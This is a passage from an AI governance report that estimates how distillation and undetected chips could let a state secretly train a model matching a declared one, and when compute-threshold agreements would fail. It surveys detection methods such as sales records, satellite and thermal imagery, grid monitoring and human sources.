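| Running the teacher | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Training the student | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ |

The rival doesn't need any compute to train the teacher, because the declaring party has already trained it. This matters because when Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the compute budget, ordinary training always produced a better model than distillation.

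How much of its own compute the project needs to run the teacher depends on its access to the model. If it buys answers through an online service, the teacher runs on the provider's chips. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million. If the project wants full probabilities, it has to run the teacher itself, which in this example takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. But a state that uses its own declared model as the teacher could do this in a declared data centre, where it might look like ordinary use.

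Only the third computation, training the student, has to run on hidden chips. A cluster of 1,000 H100e at 40 percent utilisation would need about five weeks to train the student in the middle column and about eight hours to train the one in the right-hand column. The eight-hour figure applies only if the student is already a capable model. Pre-training a 20-billion-parameter student on 36 trillion tokens would add $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or four months on the same cluster, unless the project starts from an open-weight model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is probably referring to this pre-training when it argues that effective distillation still takes a minimum amount of compute.

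Estimates of training compute often leave out the compute used to train the teacher model and to generate data with it. Epoch AI's figures exclude synthetic data generation, which for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, used about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training. A full count of the compute behind a model would include both. The omission matters less for a hidden project, because the compute used to train the student is the part that monitors have a chance of detecting.

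### The teacher's level as a limit

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Their fitted law has the form

$$L_S = L_T + M\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of student and teacher, and $M$ depends on how good a learner the student is compared with the teacher. The other letters are constants. As the student gets bigger and sees more data, the second term shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

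Past a certain point, students in the experiments got worse as their teachers improved, because the teachers' probabilities became too hard for them to imitate. A project with a small student might therefore gain nothing from access to the best model.

Some students in the experiments beat their teachers, so the limit is not absolute. A developer can also draw on several teachers with different strengths or continue training with reinforcement learning after distillation. In DeepSeek's comparison, though, the student scored 72.6 percent, below R1's 79.8. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever builds the teachers.

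Because of this limit, distillation helps a follower little when a capability first appears. The best teacher has only just reached that level, and most students will fall somewhat below it. A year later there are stronger teachers, and a student can fall well short of them and still match the old level. Distillation therefore speeds up the fall in required compute only while teachers keep improving. If an agreement froze all declared models, followers could still learn from the frozen ones, but the savings would then stop growing. A catch-up rate measured during years of rapid progress would then be somewhat too high.

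### Counting the same saving twice

Published catch-up rates already include some distillation. For example, the newer of the two Qwen models that Scher compared was trained partly on the outputs of larger models. If an analyst takes a rate of 10× a year and then divides the compute requirement by a further five for distillation, the estimated date moves about eight months earlier, but the rate already accounts for some of those months.

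Ho and colleagues ran their analysis with and without distilled models, the closest thing to a test of how much distillation contributes. For the most capable models, the central estimate was about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them. The next table gives the results for the models that used their compute most efficiently, where the effect of distillation should be clearest. Each row uses the relationship between compute and capability from a different family of models.

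| Family | Yearly fall without distilled models | Yearly fall with distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 8× (6× to 10×) | 9× (5× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 4× (3× to 6×) | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 30× (20× to 40×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |
| Qwen2.5 | Not included | 10× (9× to 20×) |

Including distilled models barely changes the results, but this doesn't show that distillation saves almost no compute, because Ho and colleagues couldn't cleanly separate distilled models from the rest. Developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Ho and colleagues suspect that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, and they think many recent models trained on synthetic data. The "without" column therefore probably includes a good deal of distillation too.

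Because we have no reliable way to remove distillation from the rate, it seems best to leave the rate alone and adjust only for access that differs from what most developers had. Those developers could generally use the text of public models, so a hidden project with the same access needs no further correction. A one-off reduction, perhaps 2×, might be appropriate for a project that can also see a strong teacher's reasoning and probabilities. The formula above gives about that figure when reinforcement learning is half of the total. A project cut off from all strong models should get a lower rate. These adjustments are guesses, but their errors are probably smaller than the error in the rate itself.

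### How much distillation narrowed the gap with China

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it also accused Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). SCSP, an American think tank, gives Anthropic's count for Alibaba as 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP cautions that these figures are allegations and have not been independently verified.

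In September the NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory (2026) that those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

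Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back.

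The two sides disagree more about how much distillation mattered. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren Millidge, who argued that most algorithmic progress is data progress, takes a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He thinks text from leading models is an excellent way to get a new model started on reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

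The agencies' case is weaker than the wording of their advisory suggests. The advisory says DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before two of the models on that list: Claude 3.7 (February 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Those two could have helped only with later versions.

The timing also doesn't fit well with distillation as the reason the gap narrowed. SCSP's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns they describe to late 2024 at the earliest, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap widened again while several were under way. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but SCSP says that convergence doesn't establish what caused it.

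The volumes are also small compared with a whole training set. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to about 144 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. Such a small share can still matter, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples show, but it would mostly affect the later stages of training.

A forecast in Anthropic's policy paper gives a rough upper limit on the compute that distillation saves. The paper forecasts that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off both distillation and China's access to restricted chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the extra 5 to 17 months correspond to a compute saving of 2.6× to 26×. Some of that saving comes from access to the chips, so distillation alone should save less. Distillation probably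 gave Chinese developers a useful boost in reasoning and coding without being the main reason they kept up.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that, for an agreement, the past gap matters less than what would happen if the leaders slowed down. The paper separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the US. It singles out distillation because distillation plausibly has a large influence and is easier to fix than most of the other contributions from the US.

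### What inspection adds to public access

If a declared model is on sale, a rival's state researchers can use its answers like anyone else and learn a lot from it before any inspection. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents that found Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

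Inspection could give away more. Inspectors may want to read the model's full reasoning to see whether it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. They may also want its output probabilities and a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. All of this is also good training material. If the declared model is not sold publicly, inspection may be the rival's only way to get any of it.

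If inspectors set 50,000 tasks and the model writes 20,000 tokens on each, they collect a billion tokens. Training the 20-billion-parameter student on them once would take $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about five minutes on 1,000 H100e. This training won't reproduce a leading model, but it could pass on a good part of one skill, especially if the inspectors tested that skill thoroughly.

| Access | What the rival can learn from | Training it can avoid |
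|---|---|---|
| Public service | Text, and sometimes reasoning | Part of the later stages |
| Inspection, only scores leave | Test results | Almost none |
| Inspection, transcripts leave | Text, full reasoning, perhaps probabilities | More of the later stages, in the skills tested |
| Weights | Everything | All of the training already done |

### Starting from the declared weights

A hidden project with a copy of the declared model's weights can match that model without training anything, and needs only enough chips to run it. A state always has the weights of its own declared model and could keep a spare copy. The earlier rate of 5× a year for matching a state's own model therefore applies only if the state can't reuse the weights, or if the model it declared is too weak to be worth building on.

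Improving on the declared model takes far less compute than training a new one from scratch. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of hard science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of mathematics problems, though some of that gain came from longer reasoning at run time. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model and raised the AIME 2024 score from 10 to 71 percent.

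At those ratios, a similar jump from a declared model with $10^{26}$ FLOP of pre-training would take $1$ to $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and at 10 percent utilisation even the lower figure would take 1,000 H100e about three years. A narrower change needs much less compute. For example, training all 200 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens about cyber attacks would take $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or three and a half days on the same cluster at 40 percent utilisation.

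A hidden run may also fail to produce a jump as large as o1's. GPT-4o had no reasoning training, whereas a declared model in 2026 has probably had a great deal, so another 10 percent of compute should improve it less. The figures apply best to a state that declares a model it has deliberately left unfinished. Inspectors could check for this by giving a copy of the declared model a modest amount of extra training, on the owner's hardware, and testing it again. If the scores jump, the state could get a much stronger system with only a small hidden run.

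Neither side is likely to hand over the weights of its declared models, and inspectors can test a model without taking its weights away. If the rival stole a declared model's weights, estimates of training compute would not help predict when it could match that model.

### Limits on access to outputs

Providers can refuse to sell to certain customers, check who their customers are, cap how much each one uses, and withhold their models' reasoning and probabilities. Anthropic has also built classifiers that look for signs of distillation, shares what it finds with other companies, and is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers. The US agencies recommend similar steps, including subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

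There is little evidence that these defences work. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and could watch it through to the launch of MiniMax's new model, so detection evidently didn't prevent the launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI said in February that DeepSeek's efforts were continuing despite OpenAI's defences. The largest campaign Anthropic had seen, which it attributes to Alibaba, came two months after it announced its countermeasures. The campaigns might have been larger without the defences, but neither company has published a measurement of how much its defences reduce what a student model learns.

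Limits should be easier to enforce in an inspection, because both sides know who is asking the questions. The owner could run the inspectors' questions on its own hardware and let only the scores leave the building. Inspectors who need to read transcripts could do so on site. A cap on the number of tokens would help less, since a thorough test needs thousands of answers and the Shanghai Jiao Tong team made use of 5,000.

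Altering a model's answers to protect against distillation is a poor fit for an inspection, because an owner allowed to do this has an excuse for showing inspectors a weaker model than the one it has. An agreement would have to forbid altering answers during tests and rely instead on controlling what information leaves the test room.

An experiment could show how much protection any of these limits gives. Two teams would train the same student model with the same compute, one on unrestricted outputs from a teacher model and the other on only the outputs the limits allow. Forecasts could then use the difference between the two students, converted into compute. Until then, a cautious analyst should assume that a determined state can get the outputs of any model on public sale.

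## Estimating how much compute could go unnoticed

The estimate depends on both the compute a hidden project needs and the detection floor, which is the most compute that monitors would probably miss. A project using undeclared chips has to get past checks on both its chips and its buildings. Making, selling and shipping chips can leave records, and running them takes a site with power and cooling. The floor can't be higher than the number of chips a state could keep out of the records, or the number it could run without anyone finding the sites.

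### Production and sales records

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so monitors can start from total production and subtract the chips whose owners they know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with public data. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

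Smuggling can make sales records very inaccurate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025 (90 percent interval), with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

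Epoch AI combined two methods. It first added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which comes to nearly 300,000 H100e. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to allow for unreported smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. For the second method, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. This gives 700,000.

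The least certain number is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and an interval of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same allegations, a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as many smuggled chips as a rate of 80 percent. The market data are no more reliable. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It took this approach from the think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

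Trade records give better evidence about individual shipments but reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that were diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 each, the price in two of the cases Epoch AI lists, $13.4 million would buy about 540 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.

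Comparing records with a physical count can reveal much larger gaps. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that those chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

For an agreement, the width of Epoch AI's interval matters more than its median. Beijing could declare its smuggled chips, which aren't necessarily secret inside China, where reselling them is legal. But if it declared 400,000 H100e of them, American analysts would have no good grounds for calling the figure false, even though the true total might be more than a million H100e higher. Uncertainty about Huawei's legal production makes China's total compute even harder to verify.

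### Chips diverted before an agreement

In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence that it had violated Plan A, the group's proposed US–China deal. The estimate assumes that China begins preparing a year before the deal and that both governments act competently.

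The group's median is about 1.5 million H100e, without accounting for the chance that monitors find the project later. The secret project in the plan's illustrative scenario has only about 500,000. That scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so these figures are 0.75 and 0.25 percent of the total. If the deal began around then, the full interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

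These figures estimate how many chips could go missing, not how many could then train a model unnoticed. The AI Futures Project thinks monitors would very likely find even the 500,000 H100e project, but it isn't certain of this, and its members had different intuitions about secret projects.

The smuggling estimate is higher, at 3 percent of world compute, but it includes nearly 300,000 H100e that reporters and prosecutors have already made allegations about. The other 360,000 or so would be about 1.6 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, slightly above the top of the AI Futures interval. The smugglers also had several years and no agreement to evade. The two estimates are therefore roughly compatible, but this only weakly supports either, since both depend on guesses about compute nobody has seen.

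### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can observe data centres without the host country's permission, but they work best on very large sites whose location analysts already know. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. In one case, the developer of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month show unfinished foundations. An inspector could check a declared construction schedule this way.

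Estimates of a known site's power are fairly accurate. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Assuming the wrong type of cooling equipment can cause much larger errors, as when Epoch's model first gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin.

Finding an unknown site is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. In the test they rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Smaller sites are harder to recognise mainly because their cooling equipment looks less unusual.

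| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

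FAS is more pessimistic, and doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres from images alone without knowing where to look. The two views partly concern different tasks. A classifier judges whether a particular building looks like a data centre, while a search has to do that for every large building in a country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to follow up. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit comes from a single piece of public research and assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. If somebody has, they say they can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers at any of these sizes.

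Thermal images could show whether a building is in use. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows the cooling systems and substations of a large data centre in Texas at work. The method's main weakness is that heat shows only that machines are running, not what they are computing. The Texas site, for example, mines bitcoin. FAS recommends more research on thermal images, and nobody has yet published a detection rate for AI sites.

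### Electricity data and inspections

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites, if inspectors can trust the meters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts (kW) including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared the power its lines delivered with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to find cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. Annual electricity theft fell by more than 80 percent.

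A small AI cluster with its own meter should be easy to spot because, unlike most businesses, it draws a lot of power day and night. Of 796 measured buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a load as steady as a cluster's would be. But about 235,000 American sites use so much electricity that 16 extra chips might not stand out, so somebody has to look inside those sites to find them.

Random inspections can cover those sites. If hidden chips are at $n$ of the candidate sites and inspectors visit a random share $s$ of them, the chance of missing every one is about $(1-s)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

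$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A smaller project is much harder to catch. With 131 hidden sites, inspectors must visit 2.3 percent of the 235,000 locations, or about 2,650 a year for two years. With 13 hidden sites, they must visit 21 percent, or about 24,000 a year.

Parshall also calculates a case less favourable to inspectors, in which the project can choose from a wider range of sites. Catching a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP spread over two years, which takes about 2,000 H100s, then requires about 6,700 inspections a year. Catching a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP requires about 40,000. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise the chips on every visit.

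These results apply to a government searching its own territory. In an agreement between rivals, the inspected state runs the grid and could supply false readings. It would also have to let foreign inspectors make thousands of visits to ordinary businesses, far more than the handful disputed at the 1963 test-ban talks. Visiting every known large data centre is more realistic, since probably no more than about 1,300 worldwide exceed 10 MW.

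Power meters can also help at known sites, where a state might secretly train a model on declared chips. In training, the chips typically alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for this rhythm in simulated readings from a whole data centre. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, and raised a false alarm 1 percent of the time. It needs at least two readings a second. Other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and nobody has tested the method on measurements from a real data centre.

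### People who know about the project

Human sources can reveal a secret project whatever the size of its building. An engineer might report it, an official might give inconsistent answers in an interview, or an intelligence agency might recruit somebody involved. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, because both have long precedents and need no new technology. They say it is unclear how well either would work. That depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

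A project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87 percent. With 20, it is 18 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, and it is probably lower in a state that punishes disclosure severely. The loyalties of people who work together may also be correlated, which makes the calculation less reliable.

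A small project needs few people to keep its chips running. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could look after 2,000 chips. Electricians, network suppliers and other staff at each site might also notice something. Researchers probably outnumber technicians, but AI agents could reduce the number a project needs, so human sources may become less useful over time.

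### How much training the missing chips could do

At 40 percent utilisation, the hardware formula gives about $6.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per H100e in six months. The table applies this figure to the estimates above and compares the results with the about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run in mid-2026.

| Stock of chips | H100e | FLOP in six months | Compared with Grok 4 |
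|---|---|---|---|
| One site at the limit of satellite detection | 10,000 | $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.13× |
| Smuggled to China, low | 290,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ | 3.7× |
| Smuggled to China, median | 660,000 | $4.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 8.3× |
| Smuggled to China, high | 1.6 million | $1.0 \times 10^{28}$ | 20× |
| Plan A diversion, low | 200,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.5× |
| Plan A diversion, stock in the scenario | 500,000 | $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 6.3× |
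| Plan A diversion, median before detection | 1.5 million | $9.5 \times 10^{27}$ | 19× |
| Plan A diversion, high | 2.8 million | $1.8 \times 10^{28}$ | 35× |

These figures are approximate and assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit would roughly double them.

The larger figures are upper bounds that would apply only if a state gathered all the missing chips into one project and used them only for the final training run. Many smuggled chips were sold in orders of a few hundred, and ordinary companies are presumably using a lot of them. The Plan A figures are also for a world in 2029 with far more compute than today's, when Grok 4's training run will probably be small by comparison with others.

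### Setting the floor

Even so, the stock estimates show that chip records alone can't rule out a hidden run as large as any publicly known one. The floor then depends on how many missing chips a state could run without being noticed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says data centres with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten agree. Below 10,000 H100e, neither satellites nor a rival's electricity data can reliably reveal a data centre.

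For a well-prepared state that allows few inspections, a floor of about 100,000 H100e seems reasonable, with a range from 10,000 to 500,000. This estimate is a judgement based on public evidence, and an intelligence agency might set the floor lower. Over six months, 100,000 H100e could perform $6.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, slightly more than it took to train Grok 4. The 1,000 H100e in this report's first illustration would be far too low for such a state.

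Much more intrusive monitoring could lower the floor fiftyfold, to about 2,000 H100e, the size of project that 6,700 inspections a year would probably detect. If the compute a project needs falls 5× a year, it would also fall fiftyfold in about two and a half years.

The floor should also come with a probability. Suppose records, satellites and human sources each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a project of a given size. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5 percent. That figure is probably too high, because real methods overlap. A satellite analyst may look at a building only because an informant mentioned it, and a project that has escaped one kind of search may be better than average at escaping the others.

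### Why the floor rises

Each generation of chips does more computing per watt, so a site can hold more compute without drawing more power. Scher and Thiergart use a growth rate of about 1.6× a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 26,000 in two years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Nebraska site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute per megawatt would grow 2.7-fold in about two years, or roughly 1.65× a year.

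The gain from one chip generation to the next can be smaller than that 2.7-fold rise. By Parshall's figures, an H100 server needs about 1.6 kW per H100e, including cooling. A server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips needs about 1.0 kW, and an efficient liquid-cooled model about 0.8 kW. A monitor who estimates the number of chips from a power reading therefore needs to know which chips are likely to be installed.

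The world's stock of compute is also growing. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, and in the Plan A scenario the total reaches 200 million three years later, growing about 2.1× a year. If a state can divert the same small share whenever an agreement begins, it could hide more than four times as much under an agreement that begins two years later. There would also be more legitimate data centres to check.

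Multiplying these two trends together would double-count the improvement in chips, because a stock measured in H100e already includes it. The floor rises with the stock if the number of missing chips sets it, or with the chips' energy efficiency if the limit is the power of the largest site that monitors would miss. The number of missing chips could stop growing once an agreement is in force. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

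Training across several sites weakens checks on individual sites, because no single building has to be large enough to attract attention. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the best conventional runs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if it continues to scale, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. Scher and Thiergart think even modest progress could force monitors to watch much smaller data centres.

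Using more sites brings more people into the secret and gives random inspections more chances to succeed. But as the limit on a single site becomes less important, inspectors depend more on the count of missing chips, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. If inspectors could show that a state had at most 50,000 H100e outside the records, they could cap their estimate of its hidden training at about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in six months, wherever the chips were.

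## Forecasting when a compute threshold stops working

A compute threshold stops working once a hidden training run can match the declared model using less compute than the detection floor. The date depends on the declared model's training compute, the saving from distillation, the catch-up rate and the floor.

### The formula

Let $C$ be the training compute of the declared model in FLOP, $g$ the catch-up rate and $d$ a one-off saving from distillation, where $d = 1$ means no saving. After $t$ years, a hidden project needs

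$$R(t) = \frac{C}{d \times g^{t}}$$

FLOP to match the model. The threshold stops working after $T$ years, when $R(T)$ has fallen to the floor $F$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{\ln\big(C/(d \times F)\big)}{\ln g}.$$

The numerator measures how far the compute requirement has to fall, and the denominator measures how fast it falls. If $T$ is negative, a state could hide the run from the start.

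A declared model might need $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. A floor of 1,000 H100e running for a year at 40 percent utilisation is $1.26 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the compute needed to match the model has to fall 40-fold to reach the floor. Without distillation, that takes 3.4 years at a catch-up rate of 3× a year, 1.6 years at 10× and 1.2 years at 20×. If distillation cuts the requirement tenfold, the remaining fourfold fall takes 1.3, 0.6 and 0.5 years at the same rates.

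The next table varies the floor, with no distillation saving.

| Floor (H100e for a year) | FLOP | Fall needed | $T$ at 3× | $T$ at 10× | $T$ at 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 2,500× | 7.1 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 400× | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 40× | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
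| 2,000 | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 20× | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 10,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 4× | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 100,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | None | Already failed | Already failed | Already failed |

The estimate for a well-prepared state that allows few inspections was 100,000 hidden H100e. With that many, the state could repeat the original run in under five months using the original methods, so against such a state this threshold fails on the day it takes effect. For the threshold to last two years while algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the declared model would need to have used $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 250 times as much as Grok 4.

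### Starting from the cheapest known run

The formula assumes that $C$ is close to the least compute that could have produced the model at the time. Grok 4 used far more than that minimum. Epoch AI scores Grok 4 at 147.1 on its capabilities index and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 148.4. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months later and took an estimated $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 86 times less than Grok 4.

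That would imply a catch-up rate of more than 3,000× a year, which is implausible. Grok 4 probably used far more compute than its capability required. Whatever the explanation, 1,000 H100e could now match Kimi K2.5's training compute in less than six months, so the threshold in the example has already failed for a target at Grok 4's level.

The example therefore applies to a future target whose smallest known run actually took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Anthropic says that most of its frontier models took at most $10^{26}$ FLOP. For a target that took $10^{26}$, the 1,000 H100e floor would work for 1.9 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, 0.9 years at 10× and 0.7 years at 20×.

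### When the floor rises too

If the floor grows by a factor $h$ each year, it rises to meet the falling requirement, and the formula becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln\big(C/(d \times F)\big)}{\ln(g \times h)}.$$

A floor set by the electrical power of the largest site that monitors would miss might grow about 1.6× a year as chips become more energy-efficient. A floor set by missing chips could grow faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If a state diverted a constant share of new chips, the computing power it added to its hidden stock each quarter would grow at roughly the same rate.

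A rising floor matters most when algorithms improve slowly. In the example, floor growth of 2.5× a year shortens $T$ from 3.4 to 1.8 years at a catch-up rate of 3×, but only from 1.2 to 0.9 years at 20×. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, $h$ may be close to 1.

Growing compute also shortens the warning that monitors get. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both sides keep adding chips. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it broke the agreement on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it waited two years. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it broke the agreement on the first day. The inputs come from a scenario in which compute doubles every six months, so the exact figures are illustrative. They measure how long a secret advance takes once it begins. That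 time and $T$, which measures when a state could begin such an advance undetected, can both be too short under the same agreement.

### When the declared model keeps improving

So far the target has been fixed, which suits a level of capability that is dangerous whoever leads. If the hidden system must instead match a declared model that improves every year, the target moves away as the project approaches it. Let $q$ be the factor by which the target grows each year, measured as the extra compute that the new level would take with unchanged methods. Then

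$$T = \frac{\ln\big(C/(d \times F)\big)}{\ln(g \times h / q)}$$

as long as $g \times h$ is larger than $q$. If it isn't, a project that starts behind never catches up.

The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues provides an estimate of $q$. The most capable models improved by 0.55 capability units a year. At the average slope for the Llama families, where $k = 0.168$, that improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{0.55/0.168} \approx 26$. The same analysis estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about 6× a year. To match the frontier, a project therefore needs about 4.5 times as much compute as the year before, even with the latest methods.

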